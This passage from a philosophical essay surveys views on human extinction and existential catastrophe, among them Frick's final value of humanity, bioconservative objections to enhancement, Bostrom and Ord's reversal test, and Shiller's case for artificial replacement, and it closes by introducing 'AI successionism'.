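Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and still thinks that people should try hard to prevent extinction. Killing more than eight billion people would be the worst catastrophe possible. It might also cause a kind of suffering that smaller disasters don't, because the victims couldn't console each other, as people in trouble often do, with the thought that it isn't the end of the world.

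An equivalence view also affects Greaves's test for existential catastrophe, which compares a loss with what extinction would remove. If extinction is bad only for the people it kills, a disaster that painlessly killed 80% of people would be roughly 80% as bad. If the threshold α is one half, the disaster would satisfy her inequality even if humanity recovered completely within a century. Only her requirement that the loss be permanent excludes it.

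The choice of definition can also move a person from one of Torres's positions to another. A transhumanist might long for a posthuman future and not mind if Homo sapiens then disappeared. If humanity includes posthumans, this person holds a further-loss view, because extinction would destroy that future, but Torres would call them a pro-extinctionist if humanity means the species. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres concludes that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what they mean by it and whether they object to the process, the result or both.

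### Humanity as something worth keeping

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as natural wonders and great works of art are. Frick thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as language, moral sensitivity, art and a sense of history. On his account, the right response to something with final value is to want it to last, so there is a reason to keep humanity going that doesn't depend on maximising the number of happy people.

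Frick uses this idea to answer what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives. If the only reason to avoid extinction is that more happy people would exist, it doesn't matter whether many trillions of people live all at once and then die out or the same number live over a much longer period. Frick thinks it does matter. He wants humanity to last longer but need not want it to be larger at any given time, and he observes that people can cherish or protect a thing without wanting more instances of it.

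Finneron-Burns objects that this argument confuses humanity with humans. There can be only one humanity, because even populations on different planets would together make up one. Frick's remark about instances therefore makes sense only if he is talking about the value of individual humans. But if respecting their value doesn't require anyone to create more of them, it allows humanity to die out, which is the outcome he wants to avoid. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion. As she puts it, people can preserve the Great Sphinx without building a second one, but humans die. Like a forest, humanity lasts only if new members replace the old ones.

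Frick could also use the forest example to repair the argument. Someone who values a forest has a reason to replace its dying trees but no reason to extend it across the next valley. Similarly, if humanity has final value, people have a reason to create enough humans to keep it going but no reason to create as many as possible. Frick still needs to say clearly which of the two he means, and how many people are enough remains an open question, but the objection doesn't defeat his main idea.

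Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, makes a more general objection to the claim that humanity has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. An endless future in which every life is barely worth living seems better than extinction. In another future, every life falls just short of being worth living, and Fanciullo expects even Frick to prefer extinction. Changing one life at a time turns the first future into the second. If humanity's own value counts for anything, then at some point along the way the lives are bad on balance but survival is still better than extinction. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks Frick could avoid it only with an arbitrary rule about when humanity's value counts. If welfare is all that matters, survival is better than extinction exactly when the good in people's lives outweighs the bad.

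Frick could accept that result. Many people think saving a great work of art is worth some suffering, and they might say the same of humanity. That is harder to say when the suffering consists of whole lives that are not worth living. But the welfare view has a drawback too. Frick imagines humans continuing as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that the previous one existed. If these people were happy enough, nothing would be missing on the welfare view. Frick's reaction is that the species has survived but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

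### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether Parfit was right about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

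Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants were reminded to think about the long term and told that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the fourth, humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

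| Participants | Basic version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British adults | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 US adults | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was correct for the general public. The researchers replicated their own main results in the US and Oxford studies, although the effect of the sterility version was no longer statistically significant in the US sample. People whose chief cause was existential risk gave the opposite answer from everyone else, even in the basic version.

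Schubert and his colleagues think that most people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. This would explain the result for zebras, if people feel less strongly for individual animals and so pay more attention to the loss of the species. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the researchers suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought about it carefully. They may be right, but the reminders all favoured the view that extinction is uniquely bad. No version pointed out, for example, that nobody would be left to miss humanity, so the higher percentages may partly reflect persuasion. None of the versions mentioned a successor either, so the experiments measured attitudes to final extinction and don't show whether people would mind if posthumans or machines replaced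 Homo sapiens.

In a separate survey of 183 US adults, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% considered human extinction bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that asked a similar question but did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In these surveys, 69% of 185 Americans, 66% of a second group of 251 Americans and 70% of 143 people in China thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that opinion has changed, because the 2019 survey offered only "bad" and "not bad", whereas the later ones also allowed "neither good nor bad", which between 21% and 27% of participants chose.

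Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad. Participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Only the last is about Going Extinct, the process of dying out. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it were painless.

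## Bioconservative accounts: catastrophe as the loss of the human form

Bioconservatives worry most that human beings might gradually turn into something else, a possibility the surveys on extinction left out. They would count this as a loss even if the new beings were happy with what they had become.

Their arguments differ in detail, but most of them fit one pattern:

1. The present human form has great value, or something of great value depends on it.
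2. Radically altering the human form would destroy that value.
3. Once the alteration was complete, nobody could reverse it.
4. Therefore, completing it would be a catastrophe, even if everyone involved were content.

Most of these authors do not use the term "existential risk", so the claim that such a change would be an existential catastrophe has to be inferred from their premises. The inference also needs a premise about how much would be lost, because showing that humanity would lose something precious is much easier than showing that it would lose most of what makes its future worth having.

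The clause about contentment matters because of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The novel is Fukuyama's main illustration of danger in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), which argues for steering technology towards therapy and away from redesigning the species. Its first chapter observes that it is easy to see what is wrong with the world of Orwell's *1984*, where the state tortures people with rats. In Huxley's world no one is hurt. Disease and loneliness have disappeared, and a ministry keeps the wait between a desire and its satisfaction as short as possible. Nobody reads Shakespeare, and almost nobody minds. Fukuyama quotes Leon Kass's description of the inhabitants as "happy slaves with a slavish happiness", who would not care if they learned that they were dehumanised. This also gives some support to the third premise, since people who don't care what they have lost are unlikely to try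 to get it back, even if they have the technology.

Fukuyama himself raises the objection that evolution produced human emotions by accident and is still going on, so there is no clear reason to treat the present set as a standard.

### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama argues that if people of every race, sex and level of talent have equal dignity, they must share something that gives it to them, which he calls Factor X. Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* quotes his definition of Factor X as "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole", where the qualities are reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness. No single one of them is enough. He holds that every member of the species has a genetic endowment that allows them to become such a whole. He gives the emotions particular weight because they produce human purposes and therefore human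 values.

Fukuyama also makes a political argument, which draws on Thomas Jefferson's remark that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama asks what will happen to equal rights once it is possible to breed both kinds of people. This is a serious concern, but it depends on some people receiving enhancements that others don't. If everyone had the same ones, equality could survive, so the argument can't show that a posthuman world of contented equals would be a catastrophe. Fukuyama would have to base that claim on Factor X alone.

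The second premise is the weakest part of this version. Even if Factor X is a combination of many qualities, changing one of them need not destroy it. A person with a much better memory can still love, speak and make moral choices. Walker asks whether Fukuyama would have denied natural rights to Neanderthals. If he would grant them, Factor X can survive a fair amount of genetic difference, and perhaps some enhancement too. The claim about genetic endowment is also false of some people few bioconservatives would want to exclude, such as a child born without most of the brain. David Hull's argument that biological species have no essences makes a purely genetic version even harder to defend.

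Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* describes bioconservatives as wanting global bans on many promising technologies. That description fits George Annas and the proposed treaty against species-altering procedures better than it fits Fukuyama, who asks for regulators who can tell good uses from bad. Bostrom replies to the argument from dignity that the concept of dignity can be broad enough to include posthumans. This addresses the fear that posthumans would lack dignity, but not the fear that a world full of dignified posthumans would still be missing something.

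### Kass on mortality

In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003), who then chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues that the main question about enhancement is whether it would be good for people even if it were safe, available to all and freely chosen. He compares complaining that the poor won't have access to something dehumanising to being served contaminated food and complaining about the size of the portions.

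For ageless bodies, Kass thinks the answer is no. *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), his essay for First Things, describes four benefits of mortality. It keeps people interested, since a professional tennis player might not enjoy a career with 25% more tennis. It gives them a deadline, without which many would never attempt anything worthwhile. Beauty and love may depend on knowing that things pass. Only mortals can risk or give up their lives for a noble cause. Kass concludes that immortals "would not be like us at all", so anyone who chose immortality would gain its benefit only by becoming someone else. He also states the third premise outright, that people cannot conquer death for a while and then decide whether they like the results.

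The bioethicist Daniel Callahan disagreed that people need death as a deadline to take life seriously. *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, in Bioethics Today, quotes him as saying, at 75, that the prospect of death had not made him think more seriously about life. One person's experience doesn't prove much, but Kass concedes that learning and the best friendships may not need a deadline.

A bigger difficulty is that the four benefits require life to end, but not at about the age it does now. Someone who lived for 500 years would still be mortal and could still die for a cause. Kass does argue against modest extensions, saying that healthy old people would find death even harder to accept and would keep asking for more time. This may be true, but it doesn't show that their longer lives would lack anything.

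His argument about generations is better. He says that most people, however healthy, stop being surprised by the world or indignant at injustice as they gain experience, and that the young bring those responses back. A society of very old people with few children might therefore lose its capacity for renewal. But this assumes that posthuman minds would grow stale as human minds do, and a technology that could stop the body ageing might also counteract this.

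### Designed children

Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel focus more on the relationship between parents and the children they design than on particular traits. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas argues that people need to see themselves as authors of their own lives and as the equals of others. A genome that someone else chose for a purpose threatens this, because a child cannot dispute it or later reject it as they could an upbringing. Habermas accepts genetic treatment of serious diseases, because it is safe to presume the child would consent. If parents routinely designed children for other reasons, he fears, people might stop understanding themselves as free and equal, and he thinks morality depends on that understanding. Losing it would be serious enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

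It is doubtful that genetic design deprives children of authorship of their lives, as Habermas's argument assumes. Nobody chooses their own genes, and someone whose parents selected a talent for music can still become a lawyer. Habermas can reply that a designed child's genes, unlike other children's, were chosen to fit the parents' plans. That difference is real and may give the child good reason to resent them, but people can resent their parents and still run their own lives. The argument also barely applies to adults who alter themselves, so it is a reason to oppose only one route to a posthuman future.

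Sandel objects to the wish to control everything. In a passage Kass quotes, Sandel calls enhancement a kind of "hyperagency" that fails to appreciate the "giftedness" of life. By giftedness he means that people's talents are not wholly their own doing. He thinks parents should be open to their child, whatever that child is like.

Kass sympathises, but points out that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and cancer, so gratitude alone isn't enough to decide which gifts to keep. He therefore wants a stronger premise, that there is a given human nature and that it is good. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, he says, and trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too. But the cockroach has lost nearly every capacity the man had, while the enhanced man might keep all of them, which weakens the comparison.

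Irreversibility is also a problem for Sandel's version, because a later generation can recover an attitude that an earlier one lost. Posthumans, too, could be grateful for their talents if they had not designed themselves.

### Jonas and the duty to keep humanity going

Hans Jonas came closest to the modern idea of existential risk in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), more than twenty years before Bostrom coined the term. Jonas held that people must act in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life, and may not gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He thought they owe this duty to the idea of humanity rather than to particular future individuals, who have no claim to be born. His reason was that creatures capable of responsibility ought to continue to exist. When forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, Jonas recommended giving more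 weight to the worse one.

This supplies the premise that other versions lack about how large the loss would be. If responsibility disappeared from the world, so would morality and everything else that depends on it.

But whether posthumans could satisfy Jonas's duty depends on what "genuine" means. If responsibility is what makes a human life genuine, posthumans who could take responsibility for their actions would satisfy the duty, perhaps better than humans do. If something more is necessary, Jonas has to say what it is and why it matters so much. He bases the duty on a theory that nature contains purposes and that purpose is good in itself, which many philosophers reject. His rule about forecasts doesn't settle the matter either, since there are frightening forecasts on both sides. A humanity that refused to become more intelligent might fail to prevent a disaster that more intelligent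 descendants would have foreseen.

### Christian versions

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, uses the term "existential risk" directly. He starts from Thomas Aquinas and gives three reasons why it would be gravely wrong for humanity to cause its own extinction.

Riedener gives three Thomist reasons to avoid human extinction. The first comes from natural law. Aquinas believed people could learn something of God's plan from their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. An individual may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, and extinction would be a complete and irreversible failure to fulfil it. The second reason is humility. A species that died of its own inventions would have overestimated its control over them and made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. The third is that humans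 alone among bodily creatures are made in God's image, so their extinction would remove the most valuable part of creation. Riedener treats avoiding extinction as a strict duty, which people can't discharge by doing more for charity.

He limits these arguments to cases in which no other intelligence replaces humanity. He asks what they would imply if people turned into a non-human AI, but leaves the question open. The first argument seems to count against such a change, because the species would end. The third could count in favour of it, because Aquinas locates the image of God in the intellect, and a more perfect intellect might be a better image. To reach a bioconservative conclusion, a Thomist would need the further premise that God's purpose is for this particular species and not for reason in general.

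Pope Leo XIV is much less open to the idea in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026, which is mainly about AI. In *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* (National Catholic Bioethics Center, 2026), Joseph Meaney reports Leo's view that AI imitates the human intellect but has no body, emotions, moral conscience or spiritual capacity. This suggests that being human involves more than intellect, which is a reason to doubt that a superior intellect could take humanity's place. Meaney calls transhumanism a form of neo-Gnosticism, after the ancient sects that valued spirit above flesh, because it treats the body as a limitation on the person.

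The encyclical accepts human limits for a theological reason. According to Meaney, it contrasts the transhumanist vision of an "enhanced and almost disembodied humanity" with the belief that the Son of God became human and took on human weakness to save people. If God chose to share that weakness, it can hardly be a design fault. But this shows only that weakness is compatible with dignity, not that losing a weakness means losing dignity, and the Church has never drawn that conclusion about medicine. Leo accepts technology that heals, educates, connects people or protects the environment. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to prevent it from dominating humanity and to free it from monopolies. He fears people "having more without being more". Like Fukuyama, he needs a way to tell healing from redesign, and a Christian who accepts everything else in the encyclical could still disagree about where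 to draw that line.

Religious belief doesn't always lead to bioconservatism. Kass recalls, with some dismay, a meeting in March 2000 at which a professor from a leading rabbinical seminary said that Judaism would only welcome the biomedical pursuit of immortality.

### Good and bad in the same nature

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Allen Buchanan objects to using human nature as a guide at all. Human nature includes good traits, such as love and curiosity, and bad ones, such as cruelty and a readiness to hate outsiders, so the fact that a trait belongs to human nature is no reason to keep it.

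Kass could agree, since he says that what is given deserves respect only if it is also good. But then whether to preserve human nature depends entirely on a judgement about what is good, which could just as well favour changing it. A better bioconservative reply is that the good and bad traits may be inseparable, so that removing the bad ones would remove the good ones too. In a 2004 essay on transhumanism, Fukuyama suggested that people without aggression could not defend themselves and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love.

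Buchanan answers that the inseparability of human traits is an empirical claim, and that organisms are often less tightly integrated than it requires. *All Too Human*, a review in *In These Times*, argues that if the human whole is as complex and fragile as Fukuyama says, genetic engineering will never get very far with it. But a failed attempt at improvement could still do permanent damage, though the people damaged would presumably notice that something was wrong. The reply about inseparable traits therefore works best as a warning about botched enhancement. It counts against the contented posthumans only if they have lost something without missing it.

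### Loyalty without an essence

Some philosophers defend attachment to humanity without claiming that human nature is good or even that it exists. Nicholas Agar calls his position in *Humanity's End* (2010) species-relativism. It holds that certain experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but may not be for members of another. Humans could therefore be right to refuse to become posthuman, even if posthumans were also right to value their own lives, because the change would cut humans off from much of what they properly care about.

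An example from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) shows both the appeal and the drawback of this view. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen the poetry, science or humour it would be turning down. Bostrom and Ord take this as an argument for enhancement. Agar could reply that poetry had no value for an Australopithecus, and that the tribe would have been right to decline. Modern humans are glad that evolution did not give their ancestors the choice, but on Agar's view they would be glad anyway, because in this example they are the posthumans.

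The weak point in Agar's argument is its assumption that what is valuable for someone depends on their species. Transhumanists are human, and many of them want above all to become posthuman. Agar must either say that they are wrong about their own good or allow values to vary from person to person. If values vary in this way, becoming posthuman would be a catastrophe by the values of some humans and a triumph by the values of others.

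Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice" that people don't need to find some special property in human beings to justify caring about them, because "It's a human being" is already a reason. This is a claim about what matters to us rather than what matters to the cosmos, a distinction Finneron-Burns borrows from him. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would go better if they took charge of humans or removed them. He thought it would be a mistake to weigh the aliens' case impartially, and that the right question is "Which side are you on?"

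Julian Savulescu replied that racists and sexists can ask the same question. He thinks a being's moral importance depends on capacities such as reasoning and feeling, which enhanced beings would have in abundance. Williams had anticipated the comparison. He argued that racists rarely appeal to skin colour alone. They invent claims about intelligence or character, which suggests that even they don't think race is a reason by itself, whereas people do treat being human as one. This accurately describes how most people think, but Savulescu can still ask whether they ought to think that way.

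Even if Williams is right, his argument applies better to aliens than to descendants, because parents are on their children's side. If every generation altered its children a little, as in the example of the brilliant descendants, loyalty might never require anyone to resist.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, unreliable service. Of those with an unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

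The test for this bias applies to anything that comes in degrees, such as intelligence or length of life. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, the test asks whether they think a decrease would be good. If they think a decrease would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels are better than all those near them, so the claim needs an explanation.

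There is sometimes a good reason to leave a human trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering buildings and clothes. The human heart may well have evolved to the best size for the body. But Bostrom and Ord argue that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best level of intelligence, because it selected for reproduction when food was scarce and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head.

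The reversal test causes trouble for Kass. In *Beyond Therapy*, the council he chaired expressed many reservations about longer lives but said it would not want shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord think the council should explain why the present span would be best. The benefits of mortality don't explain this, because if limited time makes people serious, a shorter life ought to make them more serious. Sandel may pass the test, because he seems to think parents already control their children too much. Habermas would have to say whether he agrees.

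Bostrom and Ord also propose a Double Reversal Test. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and scientists offset the damage with a permanent genetic enhancement. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without any poisoning, so that enhancement should be acceptable too.

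Both versions of the test concern consequences, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are other moral objections to enhancement. They also admit that the first version is less conclusive about very large changes. It would be a coincidence if the best level of intelligence were almost exactly the present one, but not if it were somewhere between the present level and one a thousand times higher. The test is therefore weakest for very large changes, which are the ones bioconservatives fear most.

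Bostrom and Ord try to close this gap by imagining a series of poisonings, each of which leaves people cleverer than the last, and asking at which point anyone should have stopped. A bioconservative can say that acceptable steps sometimes add up to an unacceptable change, but would still need to explain roughly where the change becomes unacceptable. Bostrom and Ord answer Kass's complaint that the beneficiary would become someone else by saying that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

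In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better, because valuing a thing partly means valuing that particular thing and not just the amount of value it contains. He accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason, and he did not extend it to preserving injustice. On this view, human life could be worth keeping whether or not humans have an essence, much as Frick thinks humanity has final value. Cohen's view also offers an answer to the reversal test, because it explains why someone might reasonably reject a change in either direction.

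It is harder to show from Cohen's argument that replacing humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a human future is worth 100, plus a bonus of 20 because humanity already exists and people value it. A posthuman future that was equally good in other respects would be worth 100, so replacing humanity would lose 20 out of 120, or about 17%. If extinction is worth 0 and the threshold in Greaves's test is one half, the bonus would have to exceed 100 for the loss to count as an existential catastrophe. If the posthuman future were worth 150, the bonus would have to exceed 200. A bioconservative could do without such a large bonus by arguing that posthuman lives would be worth very little, but Cohen's argument gives no reason to think so.

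## Transhumanist accounts: catastrophe as the loss of what humans could become

Transhumanists can agree that the present human form is valuable. They think much better forms are possible, and they fear a future in which nobody can ever reach them. The case for calling this an existential catastrophe has four premises:

1. What makes a life valuable is what the being who lives it can experience, understand and do.
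2. The boundary of the species Homo sapiens does not coincide with the boundary of those capacities.
3. Beings with far greater capacities than present humans could have far better lives.
4. Most of the value of humanity's future depends on someone eventually living such lives.

It follows that permanently losing access to those lives would be a loss on the scale of extinction, even if billions of ordinary humans went on living happily. The fourth premise is a claim about quantity, of a kind that most bioconservative arguments lack, and it needs its own defence, separate from that of the third.

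### Closing off the posthuman future

Bostrom stated the conclusion most directly in 2013, when he wrote that permanently ruling out any chance of humans changing so much that they could no longer interbreed with present people "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Such a change need not be a catastrophe in any sense, he argued, and might be very desirable, depending on what humans became. He defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life because he sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

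That claim does not cover every ban. A ban that lasted a century would not be permanent, and a ban on one technology might leave others available. The treaty George Annas wants would not by itself permanently close off the option of becoming posthuman, because later governments could repeal it. The claim also does not imply that anyone has a duty to become posthuman. If people kept the option open but never used it, nothing would be foreclosed, because their descendants could still choose differently.

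Ord holds a similar view. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, a critical survey of transhumanism in The American Scholar, quotes his remark in *The Precipice* that reaching humanity's full potential would probably involve people "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". He also writes that he loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish", which amounts to the first two premises. Together with his view that locking in the present state of civilisation would be a catastrophe, these remarks come close to Bostrom's claim about foreclosure.

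### How much lies outside the human range

The main support for the third premise is an analogy. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) describes the ways of living open to animals as a small part of those open to humans, which are in turn a small part of those that could be open to posthumans. Chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or ambition, and humans may be equally unable to understand what posthumans would care about. The obstacle would be limited mental capacity rather than logical impossibility, much like what stops people from visualising a 200-dimensional shape or remembering every book in the Library of Congress.

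In "Transhumanist Values", Nick Bostrom describes several human limits. He argues that seventy or eighty years is often too short to finish one major project. If Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy, they might have become "rigid old grumps" or reached a maturity nobody can now imagine. Some animals sense magnetic fields or navigate by sonar, so human senses are not the only ones possible. He also suggests that philosophers may have failed to settle their oldest questions because human brains aren't good enough.

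Bostrom concludes that there is a serious possibility of something very precious outside the human range, and that this is a reason to explore it. He is right to conclude no more than this, because the space of possible lives must also contain dreadful ones. The analogy makes it plausible that humans know only a small part of that space, but it does not show how much of the rest is good.

Transhumanists support the second premise with an account of dignity. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* distinguishes dignity as moral status, which entitles a being to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character. Bostrom thinks posthumans could have both, because dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its ancestry. Fukuyama worries that granting moral status to new kinds of beings would take it away from some humans. Bostrom replies that Western societies extended full status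 to women, men without property and non-white people without withdrawing it from anyone else.

Bostrom adds that modern people might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have lost no dignity. This argument is less persuasive because most of the difference is in circumstances, since a hunter-gatherer's baby raised in a modern city would fit in well, whereas bioconservatives object to changing what the baby is like.

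Transhumanists and bioconservatives would both count the world of *Brave New World* as a catastrophe, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Kass sees Huxley's novel as a picture of what happens when people master their own nature, and predicts that man will end up as "a contented cow". Bostrom used the novel in 2002 as an example of a crunch, in which a stable world government permanently stops humanity from becoming posthuman. He points out that Huxley's citizens have ordinary bodies and lifespans, and that the state has deliberately stunted their minds. Kass wants limits on technology that alters human nature, while Bostrom wants to protect people's freedom to use it as they choose.

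### Intelligence without anyone to enjoy it

Some posthuman futures would also be catastrophes for a transhumanist. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two in which intelligence keeps growing while almost everything of value disappears. Bostrom doesn't predict either one, but uses them to challenge the assumption that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has produced consciousness, language and reason so far.

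In the first scenario, people upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers then learn to split a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect them with modules from other minds. Uploads begin to hire specialist modules for things they used to do themselves, eventually including decisions about their own lives. More efficient competitors gradually drive out those who prefer to do their own thinking. In the end, only modules and vast colonies of modules may remain, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares these colonies to corporations, which are complex and capable but which few people think can feel pleasure or pain.

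In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but no longer have time for humour, love, games or art. Competition has selected those who work without stopping, perhaps for tiny gains in some measure of economic output.

Bostrom takes these possibilities seriously because today's comforts depend on conditions that uploading would remove. The economy has been able to grow faster than the population because couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support and humans take many years to mature. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days. Those most inclined to make copies would soon outnumber the rest, and average income would fall towards subsistence.

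Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this, partly because uploads would not need to attract mates. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, which might take much less effort than demonstrating them by writing poetry.

Intelligence survives in both scenarios, but Bostrom still considers them disasters. He says the first world is worthless because it lacks "the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones whose welfare matters. He would not object to it merely because machines had replaced biological humans. He uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, for conscious beings who still make time for worthwhile activities. He thinks it would be a disaster if their competitors took most of the universe's resources, even if the number of eudaemonic agents did not fall. His reason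 is the amount of opportunity lost, which is also what makes foreclosure a catastrophe.

Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising whole minds. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that the remedy requires a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level.

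This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's essay on dignity, which urges people to defend their freedom to alter themselves against would-be world controllers. He says that a singleton could be democratic and interfere very little, or might even be just a self-enforcing shared moral code. It would still need the power to hold back some kinds of mind indefinitely. Transhumanists who accept this remedy agree with bioconservatives that there should be limits on what people may become, though they would set very different ones.

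### Shiller's argument for replacement

If conscious, flourishing lives are what matter, and machines could have better ones than humans, it isn't obvious why humans should continue to exist. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) concludes that such machines should replace humans.

Shiller starts by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational bias and physical decline. Evolution gave people these failings because it favoured survival over well-being, and a designer would not need to copy them.

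Shiller's moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that when people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little sacrifice to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it from a principle that is harder to deny, that people should not benefit themselves when future generations would lose far more as a result. Someone who profits from heating the climate can't excuse this by saying that its victims would otherwise never have been born. But if different choices lead to the births of different people, the wrong must consist in choosing a worse future over a better one, rather than in making particular people worse off. Shiller argues that this gives people an equal reason to choose the better future when they can improve on the present course.

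The remaining premise is that land, energy and materials are finite, and that artificial beings could use them to support better lives more efficiently. Shiller therefore argues that once such beings are possible, humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to them.

He rules out force and suicide. Humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a strict obligation. He says people may have a right to biological children, but replacement is "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

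One objection is that imperfections make lives deeper. Shiller replies that designers could include whichever imperfections do this, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery. This resembles the reasoning behind the reversal test. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be far more diverse, but is willing to keep a token number of humans in small communities. This concedes more than it seems to, because humans would then not go extinct.

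### Where a transhumanist can stop

Transhumanists accept much of what Shiller assumes, but their most natural response is to improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects building good minds from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies not designed for repair. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. This argument about resources is weak against anyone who expects uploading to work, since uploaded people would need no farmland.

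A transhumanist can also appeal to the claims of people who already exist. Shiller's principle applies only if they would sacrifice comparatively little, which may be the case if they will die within a few decades anyway. But Bostrom argues that everyone should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman. If technology could give people now alive centuries of excellent life, they would lose those centuries by giving up the necessary resources, and the principle would no longer apply. This argument protects only existing people, so it gives no reason to have more biological children.

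Shiller calls uncertainty about machine consciousness a very reasonable reason to disagree, especially for those who doubt that anyone could ever know whether a machine was conscious. If the replacements had no experiences, the result would be the uninhabited world of Bostrom's first scenario.

However, uncertainty alone may not be enough to reject replacement. Suppose that a world of artificial beings would be 100 times as good as a human one if the beings were conscious, and worth nothing if they were not. Someone who maximises expected value would choose replacement as long as the chance that they were conscious exceeded 1%. Uncertainty is a better reason to delay replacement than to reject it. Bostrom argues that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He considers even a delay of several million years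 brief on the relevant timescale. On that timescale, there is plenty of time to study consciousness before doing something so hard to undo.

Transhumanists may also value continuity between humans and their successors. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on commitment to a vast shared project that includes the search for a more just society, the growth of science and art, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Adams thinks it matters how the future develops out of the present, just as a person cares about the shape of their whole life as well as how good each moment is. A transhumanist who agrees could welcome posthumans who developed gradually from humans and took up their projects, but object to replacing humans with beings who lacked this connection, however excellent they were.

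A continuity requirement doesn't exclude every machine, since an AI shaped by human culture might carry on the project better than some biological descendants. Shiller compares attachment to one's own species to bias towards one's own race or sex. The comparison doesn't fit Adams's view very well, because people of any background can contribute to the project, and he thinks that even beings from another planet would owe it respect.

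### The current dispute over AI succession

Shiller wrote for philosophers, but people in and around the AI industry now argue publicly about replacing humanity with AI. The view that AI should inherit the world, even if humans die out, is usually called "AI successionism".

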